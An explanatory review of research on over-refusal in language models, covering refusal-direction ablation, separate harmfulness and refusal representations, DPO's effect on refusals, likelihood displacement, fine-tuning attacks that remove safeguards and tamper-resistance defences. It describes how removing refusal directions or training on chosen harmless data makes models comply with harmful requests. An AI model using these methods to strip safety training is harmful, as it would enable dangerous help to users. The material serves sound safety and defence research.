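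Lowering *λ* also raised compliance with harmful requests. The coefficient therefore moves the boundary between refusing and answering without making the model better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Harmful compliance climbed fairly quickly as *λ* fell in Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B, but in Llama 2 13B it stayed low while compliance with OR-Bench-Hard rose substantially. Wang and colleagues suggest that heavy safety training had made Llama 2 13B so cautious that relaxing the boundary let harmless requests through first.

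### How well the separation holds on other models

The table below shows compliance before and after removing the fully orthogonalized vector from five models. OKTest is another set of harmless requests that sound alarming. The first row differs slightly from the earlier table because in these runs a classifier judged the replies to harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful requests | OR-Bench-Hard | OKTest |
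|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.6% → 5.4% | 14.8% → 65.6% | 59% → 65% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.6% → 2.3% | 5.5% → 26.7% | 67% → 68% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.3% → 0.8% | 4.7% → 30.5% | 67% → 66% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.1% → 6.1% | 27.3% → 47.6% | 96% → 95% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.2% → 2.3% | 60.9% → 74.2% | 61% → 66% |

Llama 2 7B, the model in the main demonstration, gained about 51 percentage points on OR-Bench-Hard, while no other model gained more than 26. After the edit, the two larger Llama 2 models still refused roughly 70% of the benchmark's requests.

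A small gain could mean that a model's wrongful refusals overlap heavily with its warranted ones, so little remains to remove after orthogonalization. It could also mean that one vector captures only some of the wrongful refusals. The second explanation fits Llama 2 13B better, because removing more of the shared part had little effect on its warranted refusals. The OKTest results also support the second explanation. The false-refusal vector came from OR-Bench-Hard requests, and results on OKTest ranged from a slight loss to a gain of six points. Gains on the hard XSTest questions were larger but uneven, from 1.5 points for Gemma to 29 for Llama 2 7B. Some of what the vector captures may be particular to OR-Bench-Hard, which also contains some requests that models are right to refuse.

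*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) made a similar comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, using wrongful refusals of harmless tasks on alarming text, such as judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?". It compared the over-refusal direction with the general refusal direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The similarity was only 0.41, or an angle of about 66 degrees.

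Removing the general direction cut warranted refusals from 65% to 20% and over-refusals from 55% to 25%, so warranted refusals fell more. An edit tailored to each task cut over-refusals from 55% to 0%, but it also cut warranted refusals from 65% to 30%. The tailored edit was better targeted but still far from calibrated de-refusal, because it more than halved warranted refusals, a loss developers are unlikely to accept.

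Maskey and colleagues conclude that over-refusal has no single direction and varies with the task. Their main sample has only 48 over-refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis. However, directions also differed by task when they extended the test to twelve kinds of task. From the model's first layer onwards, a simple classifier could distinguish wrongful refusals from warranted ones. The researchers acknowledge that this may reflect only the wording of the requests, which came from different datasets.

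### Representing harm and refusing

All these vectors are based on comparisons between requests the model refused and requests it answered. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, instead studied cases where a model refused harmless requests or answered harmful ones.

They examined activations at the last token of the user's request and at the end of the full prompt, after the markers that chat software inserts between a request and the reply. At each point, they checked whether a misclassified request's activations were closer to those of the harmful requests that the model refused or to those of the harmless ones that it answered.

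At the end of the user's request, the model's activations for wrongly refused harmless requests were closer to those for other harmless requests, and its activations for harmful requests it failed to refuse were closer to those for other harmful ones. After the markers that follow the request, the activations instead grouped by whether the model refused. The model therefore refused some harmless requests even though its activations had distinguished them from harmful ones.

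Zhao and colleagues raise the objection to their own reading that the later activations might still represent harmfulness, but wrongly. The model would then refuse because it had come to represent the request as dangerous. To test this, they computed a harmfulness direction at the earlier point and a refusal direction at the later one. They then described a user's request to the model and asked whether it could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. This question reverses the usual link between danger and refusal, because a dangerous request now calls for agreement and a safe one for a negative answer.

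The slides for the paper give two examples:

| Change to the activations | User wants to make a cake | User wants to make a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| None | "No" | "Certainly" |
| Shifted along the harmfulness direction | "Certainly" (towards harmful) | "No" (towards harmless) |
| Refusal direction added | "No" | "No" |

Shifting the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about danger. Adding the refusal direction produced "No" for both the cake and the bomb, where "No" means that the request is safe. That was already the right answer for the cake, so the cake example alone would have been ambiguous, but the wrong answer for the bomb suggests that the refusal direction makes negative words more likely and has little to do with how the model represents danger. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and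 refusal directions, so they are almost at right angles.

Later work partly extends this to other models. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) found weak alignment between harmfulness and refusal-related directions in Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. It derived the refusal-related direction by comparing successful and failed attacks, so that direction is only a stand-in for refusal. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plotted Llama 2 7B's activations layer by layer. Harmful requests and alarming but harmless ones formed distinguishable groups at layer 13 and overlapped increasingly in deeper layers. This is what one would expect if the model distinguishes the requests partway through and then prepares the same reply to both, although a two-dimensional plot can hide differences in other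 dimensions.

This helps explain the overlap that Wang and colleagues found. They took their vectors from the tokens after the user's request, where, according to Zhao and colleagues, activations mainly reflect whether the model will refuse. Two sets of requests that the model refuses should produce similar activations there, even if the model represented them differently a few tokens earlier.

If a model represents harmfulness separately from refusal, a developer could make refusal depend more closely on the harmfulness signal, which should reduce wrongful refusals and leave warranted ones in place. An attacker, by contrast, wants the model to stop refusing even when it represents a request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) trains models to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions, though mainly to resist attacks. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build Latent Guard, a detector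 that reads the model's own activations. On persuasion attacks against a Qwen2 model, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed the signal, so a model can lose its refusals and still represent which requests are dangerous.

The clustering is only a tendency, and the model may represent some alarming but harmless requests as harmful at both points. Tying refusal more tightly to the harmfulness signal would not help with those. The harmfulness direction also seems to vary more across types of risk than the refusal direction does, so a repair based on harmfulness may need examples from many areas.

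### One direction or several

If several directions in activation space control refusal, wrongful and warranted refusals might use different ones. Work since 2024 has found more than one refusal direction in most of the models it examined. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models for whole regions of activation space that control refusal, and found cones with up to five dimensions. In a five-dimensional cone, five directions at right angles to one another each strengthen refusal, and so does any mixture of them with positive weights.

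The number of directions that must be removed to suppress refusals may depend on the model. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026), removing one direction from the smallest Qwen 3 model, with 1.7 billion weights, raised harmful compliance from 20% to 80%. In the 8-billion-weight version, removing one direction raised it only from 0% to 7%, while removing several had a much larger effect. Removing random directions from the larger model had no effect, so the refusals did not disappear merely because the edits damaged the model. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusals with one direction in older models as large as 72 billion weights. Unlike those models, Qwen 3 models write out their reasoning before they reply, and their training differs in other ways.

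Several refusal directions need not mean several independent mechanisms. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared directions for eleven kinds of refusal in three models. These included refusals on safety grounds, refusals of incomplete requests or of things the model could not do, and over-refusal, whose direction was computed from XSTest. Pairs of directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, close to the figure Maskey and colleagues found.

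Despite these differences, adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect. The test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, chosen so that each unmodified model refused half of each group. Adding the over-refusal direction to Gemma 2 raised refusals to 98% of the harmful requests and 100% of the harmless ones. The direction for refusing help with crimes raised both rates to 100%. In Llama 3, the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect but still raised both rates, to 65% and 70%. Rates near 100% leave little room for a difference to appear, but the paper reports the same trade-off at lower strengths.

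The directions mainly changed how the models refused. Some directions produced moral objections or professional disclaimers, and others produced terse statements of confusion. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found something similar for refusals due to missing knowledge and refusals on safety grounds, which roughly match "cannot" and "should not". Each kind had its own direction. Adding either one generally made models refuse more, and the reason they gave depended on which one was added.

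For a developer, the nearly identical trade-off means that increasing refusal along any of these directions is a poor way to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The trade-off is weaker evidence about where existing refusals come from, because a strong enough push towards refusal can override whatever normally distinguishes the requests. Removing a direction, by contrast, tests whether the model was relying on it.

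Removal gave much less uniform results. The next table shows the share of previously refused harmful requests that each model stopped refusing after the researchers removed a direction:

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Mixture of all eleven kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

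In Qwen, removing a direction computed from wrongful refusals eliminated nearly three quarters of the warranted ones. In Gemma 2, the same operation left almost all of them in place. The Qwen result supports a shared mechanism, which the Gemma 2 result might seem to contradict. But the effect of the mixed direction suggests that the two kinds of refusal share a substantial component in all three models, though a direction computed from only one kind may not capture it.

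The researchers looked for that component with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a small number of active features, many of them interpretable. In Gemma and Llama, they found a small set of features active in all eleven kinds of refusal, along with many others tied to a particular style or subject. Different refusal directions can then be different mixtures of mostly the same features, which would explain why they point different ways but have such similar effects when added.

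The component that wrongful and warranted refusals share may come partly from repetitive training data. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a small OLMo 2 model and linked the concentration of refusal in a few directions to refusals that begin with the same words. If such stock phrases in safety data help produce the shared component, different training could change it.

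### What the overlap means for a repair

The evidence supports a weaker premise than the argument requires. Wrongful and warranted refusals share much of the mechanism that produces a refusal, and editing the shared part affects both. But models can also represent wrongly and rightly refused requests differently before they reply. In Llama 2 7B, using that difference removed more than half of the wrongful refusals on one benchmark with little effect on warranted ones. Other models improved less, and the overlap ranges from slight to extensive. These experiments all used open-weight models, and most of the 2026 results come from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, so a developer working with a much larger model would have to measure the overlap in that model.

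Separating wrongful from warranted refusals also required a set of harmful requests, which not every developer has. Wang and colleagues used theirs to compute the general refusal direction, then protected the warranted refusals by subtracting that direction from the false-refusal vector before making their edit. Removing the raw vector without this subtraction raised harmful compliance to 46.1%. The developer of the shopping assistant faces much the same problem, having only a file of wrongly refused questions about coke.

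## What a model learns when answers are rewarded over refusals

The developer of the shopping assistant could turn that file into preference pairs, each marking a helpful answer as better than a refusal. Honest developers build data for this purpose. *Broadening the Scope of Noncompliance*, which introduces the Allen Institute's CoCoNot data, describes a set of harmless requests that sound alarming. The institute made the set partly so that preference training on it might reduce over-refusal.

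According to the second step of the argument that the two operations are the same, rewarding answers over refusals also makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The mathematics of DPO shows how this could happen and what would prevent it.

### The DPO loss and its gradient

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual aim of reinforcement learning on preferences. A model should earn a high reward without drifting far from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of itself from before the training. A number *β* sets the price of drifting. Under this aim, the best possible model gives each reply *y* the probability

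*π*(*y*) = *π*₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*

Here *π*₀ is the reference model's probability, *r*(*y*) is the reward, and *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

*r*(*y*) = *β* log(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)) + *β* log *Z*

*Z* is a sum over every possible reply, so nobody can compute it in practice. But it has the same value for both replies to a request, and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. That makes a separate scoring model unnecessary, because the model's own probabilities can supply the difference in reward. A standard model of human choice turns this difference into the chance that a person prefers one reply, and DPO maximises that chance for the preferences in the data. For one pair, the loss is

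*L* = −log *σ*( *β* log(*π*(*y*₊)/*π*₀(*y*₊)) − *β* log(*π*(*y*₋)/*π*₀(*y*₋)) )

The preferred reply is *y*₊ and the rejected one is *y*₋. The function *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term inside the brackets measures how much more likely the preferred reply has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected reply. The difference between them is the margin. At the start, both terms are zero, *σ*(0) is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. As the margin grows, the loss falls towards zero.

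Training changes the model's weights in the direction opposite to the gradient of the loss:

∇*L* = −*β* · *σ*(*r̂*₋ − *r̂*₊) · (∇log *π*(*y*₊) − ∇log *π*(*y*₋))

Here *r̂* stands for *β* log(*π*/*π*₀), the first or second term of the loss. The leading *β* only scales the step. The *σ* factor weights each pair. It starts at 0.5, rises towards 1 as the margin falls below zero and shrinks towards 0 as the margin grows, so pairs that the model has already learned count for little. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model's output degenerate. One part of the final bracket raises the probability of the preferred reply, and the other lowers the probability of the rejected one.

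The loss depends only on the difference between the two, so a model can reduce it through either part. Suppose a model is asked how to kill a Python process, and it gives one particular answer 90% of the time, one particular refusal 9% of the time and something else 1% of the time. Making the answer certain would add only log(1/0.9), or 0.11, to the difference in logs. Making the refusal a hundred times rarer would add log 100, or 4.6. With *β* set to 1 for simplicity, the second change would reduce the loss from 0.69 to about 0.01, but users would hardly notice because the model already answered nine times in ten.

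Real answers are often hundreds of tokens long, and their exact wording can nearly always become more likely, so training can also reduce the loss that way. But when a model already tends to answer, much of the possible reduction in loss comes from making refusal less likely. The loss on this pair is the same whether the model has become better at recognising harmless software questions or less likely to refuse requests of any kind.

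### A toy model of the side effect

An invented model with two adjustable numbers shows what can follow. Let *h* be how harmful a request looks, with 0.4 for alarming but harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones. The log-odds of refusing, meaning the logarithm of the chance of refusing divided by the chance of answering, are

log-odds = *b* + *w* · *h*

The number *b* is a general tendency to refuse, and *w* is how much apparent harm adds to it. Log-odds of 0 correspond to refusing half the time. With *b* = −4 and *w* = 8, the model refuses 31% of the alarming but harmless requests (log-odds of −0.8) and 98% of the harmful ones (log-odds of 4).

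Suppose the toy model is now trained only on harmless pairs that prefer an answer to a refusal. It has two possible replies, so the DPO margin is *β* times the fall in the log-odds of refusal. Every step lowers *b*, and lowers *w* by 0.4 times as much, because the formula multiplies *w* by the request's *h* of 0.4. When *b* has dropped by 3.47 and *w* by 1.39, over-refusal is down to 0.8%. But the log-odds of refusing harmful requests depend on the same two numbers. They have fallen from 4 to −0.85, so the model refuses only 30% of those requests.

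The next step adds pairs in which refusal is the preferred response to a harmful request. These pairs raise *b* and *w* by equal amounts, so training can now combine two different updates to *b* and *w*. Keeping the log-odds at 4 for harmful requests and bringing them to −4.8 for harmless ones requires *w* = 8.8/0.6 ≈ 14.67 and *b* ≈ −10.67.

| Toy model | *b* | *w* | Refuses alarming but harmless | Refuses harmful |
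|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −4 | 8 | 31% | 98% |
| After harmless pairs only | −7.47 | 6.61 | 0.8% | 30% |
| A solution that both kinds of pair allow | −10.67 | 14.67 | 0.8% | 98% |

The last two rows do equally well on the harmless pairs, so training on those pairs alone cannot favour the third row over the second. It arrives at the second because that is the shortest way to 0.8%. The point at which the toy model refuses half of requests starts at *h* = 0.5. Training on harmless pairs only moves it to 1.13, beyond even the harmful requests. In the last row it is at 0.73, between the two groups. In the toy model, then, the damage comes from leaving out examples that show the model which refusals to keep, not from rewarding answers.

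Early reductions in over-refusal weaken the refusal of harmful requests the least, and removing the last few wrongful refusals weakens it the most. Trained on harmless pairs only, the toy model still refuses 91% of harmful requests when its over-refusal has fallen to 10%. It refuses 80% of them at 5% over-refusal and 57% at 2%.

Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) report in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* that preference training on only harmless requests cut over-refusal in Llama 3.1 8B from 8.8% to 0.4% and raised harmful compliance from 11.3% to 87.3%.

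However, the toy model represents each request by a single number, while a real model can use thousands to tell requests apart. Suppose the toy model also had a feature that was present in the harmless training requests and absent from the harmful ones, such as being about software, and that this feature had no influence at the start. Training on harmless pairs alone would then reduce over-refusal partly through this feature. By the time over-refusal reached 0.8%, the model would still refuse about 80% of harmful requests, compared with 30% without the feature. The size of the side effect therefore depends on which differences between requests the model learns to use, and these can't be determined from the loss.

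### How far refusals move together in real models

In the toy model, a change made for one request reaches another because both depend on *b* and *w*. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* estimates the same kind of dependence in real models. After a training step on request *x* with reply *y*, the change in the probability of giving that reply to another request *x′* is roughly proportional to a similarity:

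Δ*P*(*y* | *x′*) ∝ *K*(*x′*, *x*)

*K* is large when the model's outputs for the two requests depend on its weights in similar ways. In the toy model, a harmless request has the gradient (1, 0.4) and a harmful one has (1, 1), so their similarity, the dot product, is 1.4. The harmless request's similarity with itself is only 1.16, so the harmful request's log-odds fell further than those of the requests in the training data.

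The researchers tracked *K* while teaching models to refuse, using 25 harmful requests, 25 alarming but harmless ones and 25 ordinary ones. The similarity between the first two groups was particularly high and stayed fairly stable. Ordinary fine-tuning did not separate them, and the probability of refusing rose and fell together for both. Chen and colleagues found a related result in Llama 2 7B by comparing gradients. On alarming but harmless requests, the change that would teach the model to refuse resembled the change from harmful training examples more closely than the change that would teach it to answer. Both papers propose ways to separate the two groups during training.

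This work concerns supervised fine-tuning that adds refusals. But similarity between requests is symmetric, so training a model to refuse harmless requests less often should also make it refuse similar harmful ones less often.

The effects of preference training can spread in the same way. *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) trained a Llama model with about a billion weights to prefer refusals of requests that demean demographic groups, but left every request about Native Americans out of the training data. The share of these held-out requests that the model resisted rose from 32% to 73%. When the researchers held out a style of attack instead, the share rose from 6% to 39%. This second result suggests that the spread weakens as requests become less like the training data. Developers rely on the spread because no dataset can cover every harmful request.

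### Likelihood displacement

The idea that preference training can accidentally undo refusals comes from a different experiment, in which every training request was harmful and the aim was to make the model refuse more. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied what they call likelihood displacement, in which the average log probability of the preferred replies falls along with the DPO loss.

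This is possible because the loss depends only on how likely the preferred reply is relative to the rejected one. Suppose training lowers the preferred reply's probability from 40% to 20% and the rejected reply's from 30% to 3%. The preferred reply goes from 1.3 times as likely as the rejected one to 6.7 times as likely, so the loss falls. But the combined probability of all other replies rises from 30% to 77%. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if those replies mean much the same as the preferred one, and catastrophic if the probability shifts to much worse replies.

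They first looked for the effect in the simplest setting they could build, where a prompt contained a statement and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they trained three models with DPO on a single prompt at a time and averaged the results over ten prompts. The table shows the probability of the preferred token before training and at its lowest point.

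| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Preferred token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | mostly forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes" and "Yeah", but also "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", but also "sure" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |

The last row is benign, since the model still agreed. In the first, training a model to say "No" made it say "Yes".

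Their explanation starts with how a model picks a token. Each token in the vocabulary has a list of numbers, and the model scores the token by the dot product of that list with the model's current activation. DPO pushes the activation along the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list. If the two tokens are alike, what they have in common cancels, and the remaining difference can point in an unexpected direction. In an invented example, "Yes" is at −2 on a scale of negativity, "No" is at 2 and "Never" is at 3. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is −1, so the push is towards less negativity. It changes the score of "Never" by −3, that of "No" by −2 and that of "Yes" by +2. "No" gains on "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" gains on both.

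For longer replies, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = *H*₊ · *H*₋ − *H*₊ · *H*₊

*H*₊ is the sum of the model's activations over the positions of the preferred reply, and *H*₋ is the same sum for the rejected reply. If *H*₊ is (3, 4) and *H*₋ is (4, 5), the score is 32 − 25 = 7. If the rejected reply is very different and *H*₋ is (−2, 1), the score is −2 − 25 = −27. The theory predicts that pairs with higher scores cause more displacement. The researchers tested this by training models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the score range. Groups with higher scores caused more displacement in every model they plotted, and in the groups with low scores the preferred replies became more likely. Neither the number of edits separating the two texts nor a comparison of only the last activations predicted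 displacement.

They then tried to make the chat versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, which already refused most harmful requests, refuse more. Each model wrote two replies to every harmful request in its training set, which came from SORRY-Bench. A refusal always ranked above an answer, and a separate scoring model chose between two replies of the same kind. For more than 70% of the requests, both replies were refusals, so most pairs taught the model to prefer one way of refusing to another. After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on these requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on requests held back for testing. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so a conflict between helpfulness and safety cannot explain the result.

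Razin and colleagues' most effective remedy was to train on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores on a length-adjusted version of the measure, which raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again beyond that. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred reply also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less. Displacement also did not occur when the replies came from many different models and human raters labeled them.

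Later papers have mostly confirmed the cause. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that the preferred reply's probability can fall when the two replies are similar, and that the outcome also depends on how likely each was at the start. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests that changing the probability of one reply also changes the probability of others with a related meaning. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls this decline in the preferred reply's probability a critical issue for DPO and its relatives, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) seeks versions of the loss that avoid it. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) gives some support for the simpler fix, reporting that a loss with an added term for the preferred reply largely suppressed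 the decline. However, the experiments had no comparison without the term, so the decline might have been small anyway.

When a developer repairs over-refusal by rewarding answers over refusals, the refusal is the rejected reply, and DPO lowers its probability by design. The danger is that this reduction carries over to harmful requests, as in the toy model. Displacement is probably not the problem here, because pairs with one refusal and one answer tended to score low in the SORRY-Bench data, while high-scoring pairs tended to contain two refusals or two answers. A developer who wants to keep warranted refusals should still guard against both risks. Filtering out similar pairs addresses only displacement, since it would not supply the missing contrast.

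### Training on both kinds of pair

If the missing contrast does the damage, training that includes harmful requests should do much less. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, provide a test. They first fine-tuned five models on a mixture of harmless requests with answers and harmful requests with refusals. Then they applied DPO with equal numbers of two kinds of pair, one preferring refusals of harmful requests and the other preferring answers to harmless ones. Four of the models have direct results, measured on about 12,000 Arabic requests written by people:

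| Model | Over-refusal | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 16.5% → 16.3% | 92.3% → 88.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 22.6% → 17.9% | 92.8% → 86.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.6% → 13.7% | 92.4% → 89.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.0% → 31.3% | 92.8% → 96.2% |

None of the four models stopped refusing altogether, which fits the toy model. The toy model also allows over-refusal to fall without a drop in refusals of harmful requests, but the two rates fell together in three models and rose together in Llama. Including the contrast therefore limited the side effect, but no model improved on both counts.

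Zbib and colleagues also ran a version in which the harmless pairs compared two helpful answers. Switching to pairs that ranked an answer above a refusal changed over-refusal by a median of only −0.4 percentage points, and in Llama over-refusal was 3 points higher. Step 2 attributes the damage to the reward for answering, but with the harmful pairs present, that reward had almost no visible effect of its own.

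Favoring refusals over answers in training is just as harmful, as Xue and colleagues showed by training only on refusals. When Zbib and colleagues also did this, over-refusal reached at least 93% in all five models.

The second column counts refusals, and a reply that is not a refusal may still be harmless. In a sample that people checked, 25 of 44 non-refusals to harmful requests gave harmful help. The DPO results come from single runs, and some runs were erratic. With the pairs of two helpful answers, one Llama run ended at 29.5% over-refusal and another at 74.8%. The two runs differed only in how the researchers had arranged the training file, which the software may have reshuffled anyway.

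DPO sometimes changes nothing that a user would see. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe three failed attempts to make a small Brazilian Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. In one attempt, the model learned to rank the refusal higher in nearly every training pair, yet it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The training measure compares two finished texts, but the model's behaviour depends on which token it writes first. This model still began by complying. Supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of refusals and answers worked much better. A later version refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

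The rest of the data also mattered in that fine-tuning. Menezes and colleagues kept the refusals fixed and varied the share of general examples from 10% to 60%. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9% as the share rose to 50%, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. They tested only 34 harmless and 16 harmful requests at each share, so the final rise may be due to chance.

Razin, Zbib, Menezes and their colleagues used models with one to nine billion weights, and each group drew on only a few sources of training data. Larger models may separate harmful requests from harmless ones more cleanly, which would reduce the side effect, or they may spread a new preference more widely. The loss can fall in either case, or with no change in behaviour, so a developer has to measure over-refusal and harmful compliance on the trained model.

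## Fine-tuning that removes safeguards, and what resists it

Harmful fine-tuning is further training after which a model answers harmful requests that it used to refuse. The data may be entirely harmless, like the preference pairs Yoon and colleagues used, and whoever trains the model may have no wish to weaken it. There are three cases:

- Openly harmful data: the examples pair harmful requests with helpful answers, and anyone who reads the file can see what it is for.
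- Harmless data chosen to do damage: every example would pass inspection, but someone picked or arranged the examples because training on them weakens refusals.
- Ordinary customization: a company trains a model on its own documents or customer questions, and some refusals disappear as a side effect.

In 2023, research groups led by Xianjun Yang and Xiangyu Qi found that a few harmful examples could degrade a chat model's safety training, according to *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026). Qi's group also found that fine-tuning can compromise safety even when users do not intend it to. In 2024, Luxi He and colleagues identified harmless examples that are especially damaging to a model's safety when used for fine-tuning, and other researchers showed that a customer could hide harmful training from a provider's checks.

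Accidental damage to safeguards is usually much milder than malicious damage. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured both in *TamperBench* using StrongREJECT, which scores replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. The chat version of Llama 3 8B averaged 0.35 after fine-tuning on ordinary book text and 0.85 after malicious attacks. Even 0.35 probably overstates what a typical customer would see, because the researchers tried many training settings and reported the most damaging one that left the model's abilities largely intact.

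### What tamper resistance measures

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives when someone changes a model's weights or activations. A claim that a model is resistant means little unless we also know which changes the testers tried, how far they pushed them, what resources this took, and how much ability the model lost.

A safeguard can withstand one kind of change to a model and fail against another. An attacker can fine-tune all the weights, train a small set of added weights, remove a refusal direction without any training, or alter the activations while the model runs.

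Researchers usually measure the amount of fine-tuning in steps, each of which is one update to the weights, computed from a small batch of examples. Casper and colleagues found that developers of defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but that the best defences last only several hundred when other researchers attack them.

Even a long fine-tuning attack can be cheap. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran attacks of 10,000 steps on models with 6.9 billion weights, more steps than in any comparable study they reviewed. These attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which is within reach of a small company. Collecting suitable data may cost an attacker more than the computing.

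Both defences and attacks can damage a model's abilities. A defence that left a model unable to answer anything would make it safe but useless. When Hossain and colleagues maximised harmfulness without regard to ability, one attack cut the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged would probably give poor answers to the dangerous questions it no longer refused.

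Their main measure therefore excludes such cases. For each model, the worst-case score is

*W* = max *S*(*a*, *c*), over all attacks *a* and settings *c* for which *U*(*a*, *c*) ≥ 0.9 · *U*₀

Here *S* is the StrongREJECT score after the attack, and *U*₀ and *U* are accuracy on MMLU-Pro before and after it. Suppose a model starts at 50% accuracy. One attack gives a StrongREJECT score of 0.95 but cuts accuracy to 30%, and another gives 0.80 and leaves accuracy at 47%. The threshold is 45%, so only the second attack counts, and *W* is 0.80.

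### Defences applied after pretraining

Ordinary safety training adjusts the weights so that the released model refuses. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method by Tamirisa and colleagues, instead adjusts them so that the model would still refuse after an attack. As Kuo and colleagues describe it, each round of training simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning. It then measures how strongly the attacked model prefers harmful replies to refusals, and changes the original weights to reduce that preference. The loss is

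*L*(*θ*) = average of *D*(attack(*θ*)) + *μ* · *B*(*θ*)

The weights are *θ*, and *D* is the DPO loss on pairs that prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. The average runs over the simulated attacks. *B* is a penalty for getting worse at harmless text or for processing it differently from the original model, and *μ* sets how much that penalty counts. Training can simulate only some attacks, so an attacker may succeed with one it left out.

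SEAM, a method by Wang, Zhu and Wang, makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model. It uses two gradients: *g*₁, for the loss on harmful replies, and *g*₂, for the loss on harmless ones. Training minimises their cosine similarity:

*C* = cos(*g*₁, *g*₂)

In a hypothetical model with two weights, *g*₁ is (1, 0) and *g*₂ is (−0.8, 0.6), so *C* is −0.8. An attacker who trains on harmful replies moves the weights against *g*₁, for example by (−0.1, 0). The harmful loss falls by 0.1, but the harmless loss rises by 0.08, so the model gets worse at harmless tasks. If *g*₂ had been (0.8, 0.6), the same step would have lowered both losses. SEAM also trains the model to make harmful replies less likely and refusals more likely. The gradients change as the weights move, so the trap works most reliably for small changes near the released weights.

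Circuit breaking, as O'Brien and colleagues describe it, trains a model to keep its activations on harmless text unchanged while pushing its activations on harmful text until they are at right angles to the original ones. This is meant to disrupt whatever the model would have used to write a harmful answer. Some versions add adversarial training, which teaches the model to behave safely despite disturbances to its activations.

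All three methods start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material.

### What TamperBench found

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench because developers had each tested their own defences with different attacks and measures. They attacked 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to about eight billion weights. Five were versions of the Llama 3 8B chat model that other researchers had already hardened, including one with TAR and one with circuit breaking.

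Each model was tested against nine attacks. Two fine-tuned it on harmless text, six fine-tuned it on harmful data in different ways, and one altered the internal representation of the prompt without changing any weights. For the eight fine-tuning attacks, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings on each model. Searching settings for the remaining attack would have taken too much compute, so that attack used settings from earlier work and may look weaker than it is.

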